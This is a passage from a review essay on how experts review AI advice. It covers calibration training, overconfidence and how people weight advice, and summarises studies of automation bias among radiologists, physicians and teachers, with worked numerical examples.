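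The improvement in accuracy is still valuable, since it leaves fewer gaps to notice. Meyer and Singh think more knowledge and experience may remain the best way to improve diagnosis.

A total score is even less informative than a list of correct answers. Ernst, Prinz-Weiß and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy*, gave 154 student teachers six questions on the Pythagorean theorem, then told them a score that was correct, too high or too low by up to three points. Higher false scores made the students more confident that they could do well. But on a second set of six questions, the accuracy of their confidence ratings didn't depend on whether the score had been true. Someone who hears that she got four out of six still has to work out which two she missed. (The study had no group without feedback, so it can't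 show whether a true score is better than nothing.)

### Practising confidence ratings

In calibration exercises, people answer many questions, rate their confidence in each answer, and then see how often they were right at each confidence level. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran two experiments of this kind in *Training for calibration*. The first had 11 sessions of 200 ratings each, with detailed feedback after every session. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment had only three sessions and much the same result.

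This speed suggests that people mainly learned to report different numbers. A participant who sees that she is right on only 75% of the answers she marks as 90% certain can start saying 75%, and she needs to learn this only once. Like the better-calibrated expert in the table, she would still be no better at picking out her mistakes.

After the training, people did somewhat better on several related tasks that involved judging probabilities, but no better on two others. They may have learned a rule such as "subtract 15 points", which would explain the mixed results because the right amount to subtract depends on the questions. On easy questions, where people are often underconfident, the rule would make their calibration worse.

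A commercial calibration course seems to have made intelligence analysts less confident in general, whether or not they needed to be. They had been overconfident when giving ranges for unknown numbers, and the course improved their calibration on that task. But they had already been underconfident on two-option questions, and they became more so after the course.

Feedback on how accurate people's confidence ratings are can improve those ratings more than corrected answers alone. In a military study, image interpreters who received data on how accurate their past ratings had been gave somewhat better confidence ratings than those who got back their corrected reports and the images. Their ratings were still mostly inaccurate after two practice sessions. Kuhn's residents received only the equivalent of corrected reports, so a summary of how often they were right at each level of confidence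 might have helped them more.

Learning about a subject and learning about one's own confidence can have opposite effects. In an experiment published in 2000, feedback on people's judgements improved their calibration but not how well their confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Information about the subject improved this second ability but made people more overconfident. The experimenters concluded that the two are separate skills that need separate training. The introductory courses that increased overclaiming may have had a similar effect to the information about the subject.

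### Forecasting tournaments

The largest test of training comes from forecasting tournaments funded by the American intelligence community, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. One research group randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a short course on probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average different estimates and watch for common biases.

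*Developing expert political judgment* analysed this training over all four years of the tournament. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6–11% compared with no training, which would lower a score of 0.200 to between 0.178 and 0.188. The gain is small but impressive for an hour's work, and it appeared every year on questions about many countries and topics. Results from the first two years also showed better calibration and resolution, so the training did more than make people cautious.

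But in a forecasting tournament, unlike in a quiz, resolution measures how well a person's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster can improve it by reading more about each event, and the course may have improved it by getting people to look up past cases. This would make their forecasts better without making them more aware of what they don't know.

A habit of looking things up could also help a physician who checks automated advice, even when she doesn't doubt herself. But a course on world events may not give her that habit. The forecasters used their training on the kind of question it was designed for, and also had clear outcomes, scores and repeated practice. Philip Tetlock's earlier research found that political experts without these advantages forecast no better in their own field than knowledgeable people from outside it.

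### Doubting an answer at the right moment

Some methods try to change how people judge a particular answer instead of training them beforehand. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked with Asher Koriat on one in which people write down reasons before rating their confidence. Calibration improved moderately when people wrote a reason why their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote only a reason why it might be right, presumably because they had already thought of reasons in favour.

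This could help a reviewer who has the relevant fact somewhere in memory but hasn't thought of it. For example, a physician who has to write one reason not to prescribe trimethoprim might remember that it affects folate, and then recall that methotrexate does too. It would help less if she firmly believed that the interaction matters only at high doses, because she might well dismiss the reason as soon as she had written it. And if she had never heard of the interaction, she would have nothing relevant to write. (A related method asks physicians to judge how reliable an AI tool's suggestions are, but in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a trial with only 20 physicians, this didn't improve their diagnoses.)

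Waiting before judging can help people predict which things they will remember. A meta-analysis cited by Fraundorf and colleagues found that people's predictions correlated 0.42 with their later test performance when they predicted right after studying, and 0.75 when they waited. Right after reading something, people still have it in mind, so nearly all of it seems well learned. Later they have to retrieve it, and if they can't, they can tell that they may have forgotten it.

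This improvement is in resolution, since people got better at telling which items they knew, and it required no training. But it depends on trying to remember and failing, so it wouldn't help a physician who easily recalls a wrong rule about methotrexate.

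## How a reviewer's self-confidence affects the use of advice

An overconfident reviewer is likely to reject good advice when it contradicts her. She is likely to accept bad advice when it repeats her own mistake, or when she wrongly assumes that she knows the subject. Researchers have mostly studied the rejection of good advice. They generally find that people give too little weight to advice from AI systems, but their results differ on whether people overrate themselves or underrate the system. Most participants were lay volunteers. Two experiments tested practising doctors, and neither shows that overconfidence made them miss errors.

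### Two ways to catch an error

The formula below separates errors that a reviewer catches because she can refute them from errors she catches by looking the point up. It is a simplified illustration, not an established model.

chance of catching an error = k·d + (1 − k)·g·v

- k is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer has the knowledge to refute.
- d is the chance that she notices one of those errors.
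- g is the chance that she recognises a gap when she lacks the knowledge.
- v is the chance that looking the point up reveals the error.

Suppose d is 0.8 and v is 0.9. An expert who can refute 60% of the errors and recognises 30% of her gaps catches 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 59%, of the errors. The table compares her with a less expert reviewer and shows how the share caught changes when each recognises more of her gaps.

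| Reviewer | k | g | Caught from knowledge | Caught by looking up | Total caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.3 | 48% | 11% | 59% |
| Expert, more aware | 0.6 | 0.6 | 48% | 22% | 70% |
| Less expert | 0.3 | 0.3 | 24% | 19% | 43% |
| Less expert, much more aware | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24% | 50% | 74% |

The less expert reviewer in the last row does best, but she takes more time. If the same shares applied to correct statements, she would look up 56% of everything she read, while the expert in the first row would look up only 12%. There is also no good evidence that less expert people recognise close to 80% of their gaps. She would have to recognise about 55% of hers to match the expert's 59%.

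The expert in the first row misses 41% of the errors. She had the knowledge to refute 12% but didn't notice them, she didn't recognise her knowledge gap for another 28%, and her look-ups failed for the last 1%. An expert who recognised 90% of her gaps but noticed only 44% of the errors she could refute would also miss 41%. You therefore can't tell from a count of missed errors whether a reviewer was unaware of her gaps or not paying attention.

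The formula also makes no distinction between noticing a conflict and acting on it. In practice, a reviewer has to trust her own knowledge enough to overrule the advice, so lowering her confidence can do harm as well as good. Suppose a warning about overconfidence doubles her g to 0.6 but also makes her doubt what she knows, so d falls to 0.6. She then catches 0.36 + 0.216, or about 58%, slightly less than before.

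### How much weight to give a number

When advice is a number, a reviewer can combine it with her own estimate instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose an expert and a system each predict how many days a patient will take to recover from an operation. Their errors average zero and are independent, so when one is too high the other is no more likely to be. If she gives the advice a weight of w and her own estimate the rest, then:

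variance of the final error = (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × advice variance

best w = own variance ÷ (own variance + advice variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 10 days, both variances are 100, and the best weight is a half. The final error then has a variance of 25 + 25, or 50, and a standard deviation of about 7 days.

Now suppose the expert thinks the standard deviation of her own errors is only 5. She gives the advice a weight of 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 0.2, and the variance is 64 + 4, or 68. This is worse than the 50 that the correct weight would give, but much better than the 100 she would get by ignoring the advice, so she loses about a third of the possible benefit through overconfidence. She is also too sure of the result, expecting a standard deviation of about 4.5 days when the real one is about 8.2.

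She could have arrived at the same weight of 0.2 without being overconfident. If she judged her own errors correctly but thought the system's had a standard deviation of 20 days, the formula would give 100 ÷ (100 + 400), which is also 0.2. She would then be less sure of her revised estimate than the overconfident expert, because she would expect its error to have a standard deviation of about 8.9 days. Someone who saw only how far each expert moved towards the advice couldn't tell which of them was overconfident.

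Overconfidence can help if the reviewer also overrates the system. Suppose the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the system's have a standard deviation of 20, but she thinks the system's is also 10. If she judged herself correctly, she would weight the two estimates equally and end up with a variance of 125, which is worse than the 100 from her own estimate alone. If she thought her own standard deviation was 5, she would give the advice a weight of 0.2, which happens to be the correct weight, and the variance would be 80.

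### When overconfidence leads to each mistake

In the recovery example, the expert already has an estimate to weigh the advice against, so overconfidence leads her to rely on the advice too little. But someone reading a language model's answer line by line often has no answer of her own to compare with a given sentence, or has one that agrees with it.

| What she believes about the point | If the advice is right | If the advice is wrong |
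| --- | --- | --- |
| The truth, and she is sure | She accepts it | She rejects it, if she notices the conflict |
| The truth, but she is unsure | She accepts it | She may give in and accept it |
| Something false, and she is sure | She probably rejects it | She accepts it if it matches her belief |
| Nothing definite, but she assumes she knows the subject | She accepts it | She accepts it |
| Nothing definite, and she knows that | She looks it up | She looks it up and probably finds the error |

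The same false belief can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance. The physician who is wrong about methotrexate would accept the model's bad advice, and she might well dismiss a correct warning as overcautious. Underconfidence can also cause over-reliance, if a physician who knows about the interaction doubts herself and defers to the model.

Researchers usually ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the advice and count how often they switch when the two differ. This is a good way to find under-reliance. It leaves out every case in which the participant and the system made the same mistake, because there was nothing to switch. Such cases needn't be rare. In a two-option task where the participant is right 80% of the time and the system 75%, with independent errors, the participant already agrees with a fifth of the system's wrong answers before she sees them. The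 share would be higher if the same questions misled both. (Studies that plant errors in advice can count these cases.)

### People who overestimate their scores

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves make less use of advice. The 249 participants, lay people from an online panel, answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI system's suggestion for each, and could then change their answer. The system was right on four of every six questions. After each batch of six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

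In the first batch, 101 people overestimated their score. When they initially disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer 32% of the time on average, compared with 53% for people who estimated their score accurately. Their final answers were also right less often, 45% of the time compared with 61%.

Experts who overestimate their scores seem to give advice too little weight, but comparing them with other experts is partly circular. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, which makes her more likely to have overestimated it. Suppose two people each think they got four questions right, and each initially disagreed with two correct suggestions. One switches to the suggested answer both times and gets four right. The other keeps her answers and gets two right. Only the second counts as an overestimator, although they were equally confident.

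Another result makes this more than a theoretical worry. When participants had been right and the system wrong, overestimators kept their right answer only 27% of the time on average, and underestimators 67%. If overconfidence had simply made people stick to their own answers, overestimators should have kept more of their right answers too. But giving up a right answer also lowers the score. (Each batch contained only two wrong suggestions, so these percentages are rough.)

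He and colleagues also tried to change people's self-assessment. Between the two batches, about half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why their wrong choices were wrong. The others answered the same four questions without feedback. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

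The tutorial had mixed effects on participants' use of advice. The accuracy of overestimators' final answers rose from 46% to 51%, and from 27% to 41% when they had initially disagreed with the system. None of their gains passed the strict significance threshold the researchers had set for testing several hypotheses. Underestimators' accuracy clearly fell, from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made underestimators think they were better than the system, or put them off by showing them its mistakes, since the system gave wrong advice on two of the four questions.

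Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern without any effect of the tutorial. Someone who does unusually well on six questions by luck will often have underestimated her score, and she will probably do worse on the next six. People who overestimated their scores and were unlucky would improve for the same reason, and both underestimators and overestimators would misjudge themselves by less. The researchers assigned the tutorial at random, so comparing people with and without it avoids this problem. On the second batch, people who had the tutorial did not differ significantly from those who didn't in accuracy or in any measure of reliance.

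### Calibrating confidence before people see advice

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked for a confidence rating on every case instead of inferring confidence from a total score. In three studies, lay participants from an online panel read short profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first study, 94 participants guessed incomes, rated their confidence, saw an AI system's suggestion and made a final decision. Those with poorer calibration were more often wrong in their final decision, both when the system was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Poor self-knowledge might explain this, but so might poor skill at the task, since people who are bad at guessing incomes will tend to be overconfident and will also make more wrong decisions with or without advice.

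The second study compared three ways to improve calibration among 241 participants, with no AI system involved. Calibration improved when participants wrote down why an answer might be wrong or got feedback on their past answers and confidence ratings, but not when they bet on their answers. Participants who got no help were the worst calibrated, yet they considered their confidence more appropriate than the two successful groups considered theirs. People who need such training may therefore see little reason to ask for it.

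In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 117 people to work with the AI system either after the feedback exercise or without it. The exercise consisted of 20 practice predictions. After each one, people saw the right answer and whether they had been too confident or not confident enough, and at the end they saw a summary. When the system was right, people who had done the exercise ended up wrong less often than the others, but when it was wrong, they did so about as often. Calibrating people's confidence therefore seemed to reduce under-reliance on the system but not over-reliance.

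Even the reduction in under-reliance is hard to interpret. The exercise also taught people about incomes, and their answers before seeing any advice were more accurate than the other group's. They got 78% right on their own, while the system got 75%. Someone who starts with the right answer is less likely to finish with a wrong one, however they treat the advice. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on initial accuracy. When they analyzed only the cases where people had initially disagreed with the system, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

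People who had done the exercise more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the system, and this was the clearest change in behaviour. Doing so is sensible if both are well calibrated, but it sometimes fails. The system was well calibrated. Its confidence averaged 60% on ten of the 20 cases, of which it got six right, and 90% on the other ten, of which it got nine right. Yet its confidence was misleading on seven cases, because it gave six right answers with low confidence and one wrong answer with high confidence. On these seven cases, people who had done the exercise made more errors than the others. Since six of the seven suggestions were right, many of the extra errors may have come from people overruling correct advice given with low confidence.

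### Overrating oneself or underrating the system

As the recovery example showed, people can give advice too little weight because they overrate their own information or underrate the system's. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried to separate these two causes in a fact-checking experiment with lay participants. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw an AI system's estimate of the probability that it was true, and they could search the web. The researchers paid them for accuracy and told them that the estimates were calibrated.

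Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed the system (73.3%). When the system gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they knew or found out things that its estimate didn't reflect. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it, so the two differences cancelled out.

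Participants were also badly overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Their calibration was particularly poor when they hadn't consulted an outside source.

In a second stage, different participants judged some statements with the system's estimates and others without them. The researchers estimated that people responded to the system's estimates about as strongly as they should have, but responded too strongly to what they knew or had found themselves. The participants behaved like the expert who thinks her own standard deviation is 5, not like the one who thinks the system's is 20. This is the most direct evidence that overconfidence causes under-reliance, although it depends on a statistical model in which everyone combines information by the same rule.

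The researchers attribute at least 7.7% of the wrong classifications to mistakes in combining the two kinds of information. The true share could be larger, but many of the errors may have other causes.

The experiment also shows how advice can discourage checking. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the system was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. Other measures of effort, such as whether they used outside sources, changed similarly. This did little damage to the quality of their own information. But the system's confident estimates were usually right, so people mostly saved effort on statements that needed less checking. If a system were often certain but wrong, people would put the least effort into the statements that most needed checking.

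Showing people the advice made little difference to accuracy on this task. The researchers predicted 75.1% accuracy if the system decided the clear cases and people decided the rest after seeing its estimates, and 74.8% if people decided the rest without seeing them. In a second-stage test, the two arrangements did not differ significantly in accuracy. The system was GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers estimate that with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of people and model would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

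### Radiologists who saw an AI system's predictions

Experts in the strict sense might use advice differently from volunteers checking facts. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities for various conditions in some cases, and the patient's clinical history in some. The average assessment of five specialists served as the correct answer.

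The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions brought their assessments about 18% closer to its own but didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Clinical history improved the diagnoses slightly.

The average combined benefits and harm. The predictions helped when the system gave a condition a very low probability, and hurt when it gave one somewhere in the middle. The researchers also looked at 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without the system. The predictions helped these radiologists on cases where they had been unsure without the system, but hurt where they had been confident that a condition was absent.

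An overconfident reviewer who ignored advice would be unaffected by it. Advice harmed these radiologists on the cases they had felt sure about, so they must have replaced their assessments with worse ones. Some of this could have happened without any advice, since a radiologist who gives an extreme assessment on one reading will often give a less extreme one on another. That doesn't explain why uncertain predictions did harm, because the researchers sorted the cases in that comparison by the system's probability, not the radiologists'.

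The researchers conclude that radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. A radiologist who makes both mistakes can underweight a prediction and still follow it too far. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the system's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 6. If the prediction were independent of her own reading, she should move to odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. She gives it only half its proper weight on the logarithmic scale that the researchers use, so she multiplies the odds by the square root of 6, about 2.4, and arrives at 38%. But if she and the system were both reacting to the same shadow on the image, the prediction would add little to what she had already taken into account.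 The right multiplier might be only 1.5, and the right answer 27%.

This interpretation differs from the one in the fact-checking study, where people gave their own information too much weight. The radiologists' main problem was giving too little weight to the system's information. Most didn't openly distrust the system, as only 16% said in a survey at the end that it was inaccurate. It isn't clear whether the difference between the studies comes from expertise, the task, or how the two research teams modelled people's judgements.

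### Danish physicians and a familiar test

The second experiment with doctors shows that professionals can discount AI for reasons unrelated to how they rate themselves. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 practising primary care physicians in Denmark written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians made diagnosis and treatment decisions before and after receiving a result. The researchers randomly presented the result as coming from either an AI prediction or a dipstick, a common urine test, and kept its accuracy the same.

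Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less when a result came from AI than when it came from an equally accurate dipstick. Because they were randomly assigned, the two groups should have been about equally confident in their own judgement, so overconfidence can't explain the difference. Overconfidence could still have made both groups respond too little. In the weighting formula, the physicians acted as if the AI prediction had a larger variance than the dipstick result. The reason may be scepticism about AI, as the researchers suggest, or long familiarity with dipsticks.

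About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI prediction. They worked in clinics that used less technology, but treated patients and prescribed much as their colleagues did. Physicians who used the prediction overlooked that positive and negative results weren't equally informative, and they counted the same evidence twice when they also saw a second result that added nothing new. Huang and colleagues report that such mistakes led physicians to prescribe antibiotics more often when they had the AI prediction. Persuading more physicians to use the prediction wouldn't in itself correct these mistakes.

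### Feeling expert, and advice that sometimes doesn't come

People who consider themselves experts may also reject advice because they are tired of evaluating it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied this in a preregistered online experiment on personal finance decisions (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026). They counted people as experts if they rated their own financial expertise highly, with or without credentials. One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group knew that its system would give advice on only some decisions.

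The selective system made people who felt expert more likely to accept the advice they received, and tended to make people who rated their expertise low less likely to accept it. When people received advice every time, those who felt expert accepted less of it as the experiment went on. They weren't reacting to bad advice or bad results, because the advice was always appropriate and nobody learned whether their decisions had been right. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of comparing the advice with one's own judgement every time, as people who feel they have a judgement of their own must do.

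If this is right, some apparent overconfidence is weariness. An earlier experiment that He and colleagues cite also suggests that people can rely less on a system without thinking less of it. People who considered themselves very familiar with a task said they trusted an intelligent assistant more than others did, but they relied on it less.

Accepting more advice helped in the finance experiment only because all of the advice was good. A reviewer who becomes more receptive might also let more errors through, but Wolczynski and colleagues couldn't test this because they gave no bad advice. They also withheld advice at random, so people couldn't infer from its absence how hard a decision was. A system that withheld advice likely to be wrong would keep some errors from reaching the reviewer. It would also give her a reason to look up a point she would otherwise have felt no need to check.

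## Experts checking automated scores and image readings

Experts often let wrong scores and image readings stand, sometimes even when they have everything they need to find the error. In experiments, radiologists were far less accurate when an AI system's suggestion was wrong. In another experiment, a wrong mark influenced the marks teachers gave, even though they had a list of which of the student's answers were correct. None of these experiments tested whether the experts who knew least about their own limits missed the most errors.

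### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The usual benchmark for this kind of review is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The researchers simulated the system, so they could decide when it would be wrong. It was right on the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

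The table combines the accuracy figures with the group sizes and experience given in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
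| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions doesn't measure the harm done by the wrong ones, because nobody read the mammograms without the system. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% correctly on her own, the right suggestions raised her accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. The two columns also cover different mammograms, which may have differed in difficulty.

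The radiologists' review added little to the system's accuracy. If all the percentages refer to the 40 test mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist corrected about two of the 12 wrong suggestions and gave a wrong rating on about six of the 28 where the suggestion was right. That is about 62% right overall, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists got about 71% right.

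The experiment was an unusually harsh test because the system was wrong on 30% of images after a perfect start. It is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

The inexperienced radiologists were less confident in themselves than the other two groups were. On a ten-point scale, they gave the system's accuracy a median of nine and their own ratings a median of two. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this low confidence may have made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. If so, recognising a gap didn't protect them. A radiologist who doubts her reading of an image may have nothing to consult except the suggestion itself, whereas a physician who doubts what she knows about a drug can open a reference.

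### Missed cancers and false alarms

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer pilot study, which Yan Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms on their own, then did so again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The final test set had 60 cases, including 40 cancers, of which the system missed 14. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

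Cameras tracked where the readers looked. With AI, readers fixed their gaze on the cancers that the system had missed 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI, and for slightly less time at each point. Chen and colleagues consider this consistent with automation bias, but the differences are small, and readers may also have looked less closely because they had seen the images before.

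On normal mammograms that the system had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it, which complicates the explanation. With AI, they recalled fewer patients for further tests in both kinds of case. They may have become more reluctant to recall patients by the second round, which was always the one with AI. The scores the system displayed may also have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did when the system showed its own marks with scores of 10% and 35%.

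False alarms had the opposite effect in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries (aneurysms) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On the scans where the system wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without AI and 23% after seeing the false finding. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the most experienced readers could be partly luck.

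AI can mislead radiologists on particular images and still improve screening as a whole. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The overall effect depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose that marking a cancer raises a reader's chance of finding it by 8 points (an invented figure), and that failing to mark it lowers her chance by 32 points, as in Chen's study. If the system misses 10% of cancers, her sensitivity rises by 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 32 = 4 points. If it misses 35%, as it did in Chen's test set, her sensitivity falls by 6 points.

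### Whether skill protects a reader

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suggested that computer assistance could harm the best mammogram readers most. They reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals, 30 of them radiologists, read 180 mammograms both with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks areas a reader might overlook. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average.

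Povyakalo and colleagues ranked the readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal mammograms without the software:

discriminating ability = share of cancers recalled − share of normal cases recalled

They also rated the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by how many readers had missed it without the software. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six most discriminating readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

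The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. A skilled reader might notice something faint, see that the software hadn't marked it, and dismiss it. This explanation is plausible but has only limited support from the analysis. When the researchers looked separately at the cancers the software had marked and those it had missed, the effect on the most discriminating readers wasn't significant in either set.

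Regression to the mean could explain much of the loss. The researchers chose the best six readers partly by their unaided readings of the same cancers, so some of the six had probably been lucky. Without the software, the six found 40% of the difficult cancers, while the other 44 readers found 29%. If that advantage had been pure luck, the six would have fallen back to about 29% on a second reading even without software, which would account for 11 of the 14.5 percentage points lost. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression mattered much, because discriminating ability was only weakly related to the share of cancers a reader found. They call their analysis exploratory and chose the dividing lines between groups after looking at the results.

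A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), addressed this problem using chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, who gave a probability for each of 15 conditions or findings. The researchers measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another, so a lucky unaided reading couldn't make AI look harmful on the same case. Measured this way, unaided skill did not reliably predict who benefited from AI. When the researchers used the same patients for both measurements, less accurate radiologists seemed to benefit substantially more, which they attribute to regression to the mean.

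Experience didn't predict who benefited from AI either. Radiologists differed a good deal in how AI affected them. Relative to their own unaided readings, the half who benefited most did about 0.8 points better on a 100-point scale of error than the other half. When the researchers used years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools to predict who would benefit, the groups predicted to benefit more and less differed by only about 0.02 points.

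The AI system's accuracy mattered more. Seeing its probability reduced radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points when it was within 20 points of the correct one, but increased their error by almost 17 points when it was off by more than 80. The system rarely made such large mistakes, but radiologists evidently didn't dismiss them.

Other studies have found that beginners benefit more. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, reports this pattern in several papers, including one in which AI helped less experienced readers detect lung nodules nearly as well as experts. Many of the studies it reviewed had only one reader at a given level of experience, so I would give more weight to Yu and colleagues' result for chest X-rays.

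The average benefit people get from AI also doesn't measure how well they resist its errors. A beginner might gain the most from good suggestions and lose the most from bad ones, and these effects could cancel out in an average. This may be why experience made a clear difference in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, where the researchers looked at wrong suggestions separately, but not in Yu and colleagues' averages.

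### A wrong mark on a student's work

When radiologists miss an error, it is difficult to rule out that they couldn't read the image well enough. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a much easier task. They showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing whether each of the student's five answers was correct. The teachers then gave their own mark.

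The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague, and told the others that it came from an AI grading system. They also randomly varied the student's work. Four of the five answers were correct in one version, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while only one was correct in the other, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off in either version.

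| | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 was too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 was too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if teachers believed the mark came from AI. That figure is adjusted for differences between the groups, such as subject, county and age. The raw averages differ by about 14%.

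When the mark was too lenient, there was no reliable difference, though the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the effect of the AI label was significantly larger for harsh marks.

Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one on average, and the AI label added only about 0.3. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, is a likely reason. But no group marked this exercise without seeing a 5 first, so the experiment can't separate anchoring from teachers' own ideas about marking. A teacher might give some credit for effort, for example, or consider the one wrong answer the most important. (The effect of the label remained when the researchers counted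 any mark within a point of 8 as fair.)

For harsh marks, the AI label increased the error by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The estimates were small and could have been due to chance among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. The effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience.

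In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou says that the people one might expect to be the most critical users of AI were the most likely to defer to it. But according to the paper, differences between groups need cautious interpretation because the intervals for some groups overlap, including those for younger and older teachers. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly. For example, if the estimate for older teachers were 0.15, give or take 0.30, it would be compatible both with no effect and with nearly the same effect as among younger teachers.

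Goulas and colleagues tried to explain the effect by asking teachers, after they had given their mark, what they thought of the original grader. In their statistical analysis, the grader's perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect for harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The researchers treat them as suggestive. A teacher who had just left a mark unchanged might also rate the grader as competent to justify her decision.

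The paper also seems to contradict itself. It reports that teachers rated the AI grader's ability lower than the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, but it explains the deference by claiming that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability. The label's effect is well supported because the researchers assigned it at random, but the reason for the effect is still unclear.

On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade, rating their willingness at about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet they gave AI's harsh marks more weight than a colleague's, while the Danish physicians in the previous section gave AI less weight than an equally accurate urine test. A reviewer's or institution's general opinion of AI therefore doesn't seem to be a good guide to how reviewers will treat its output.

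### Missing an error without a knowledge gap

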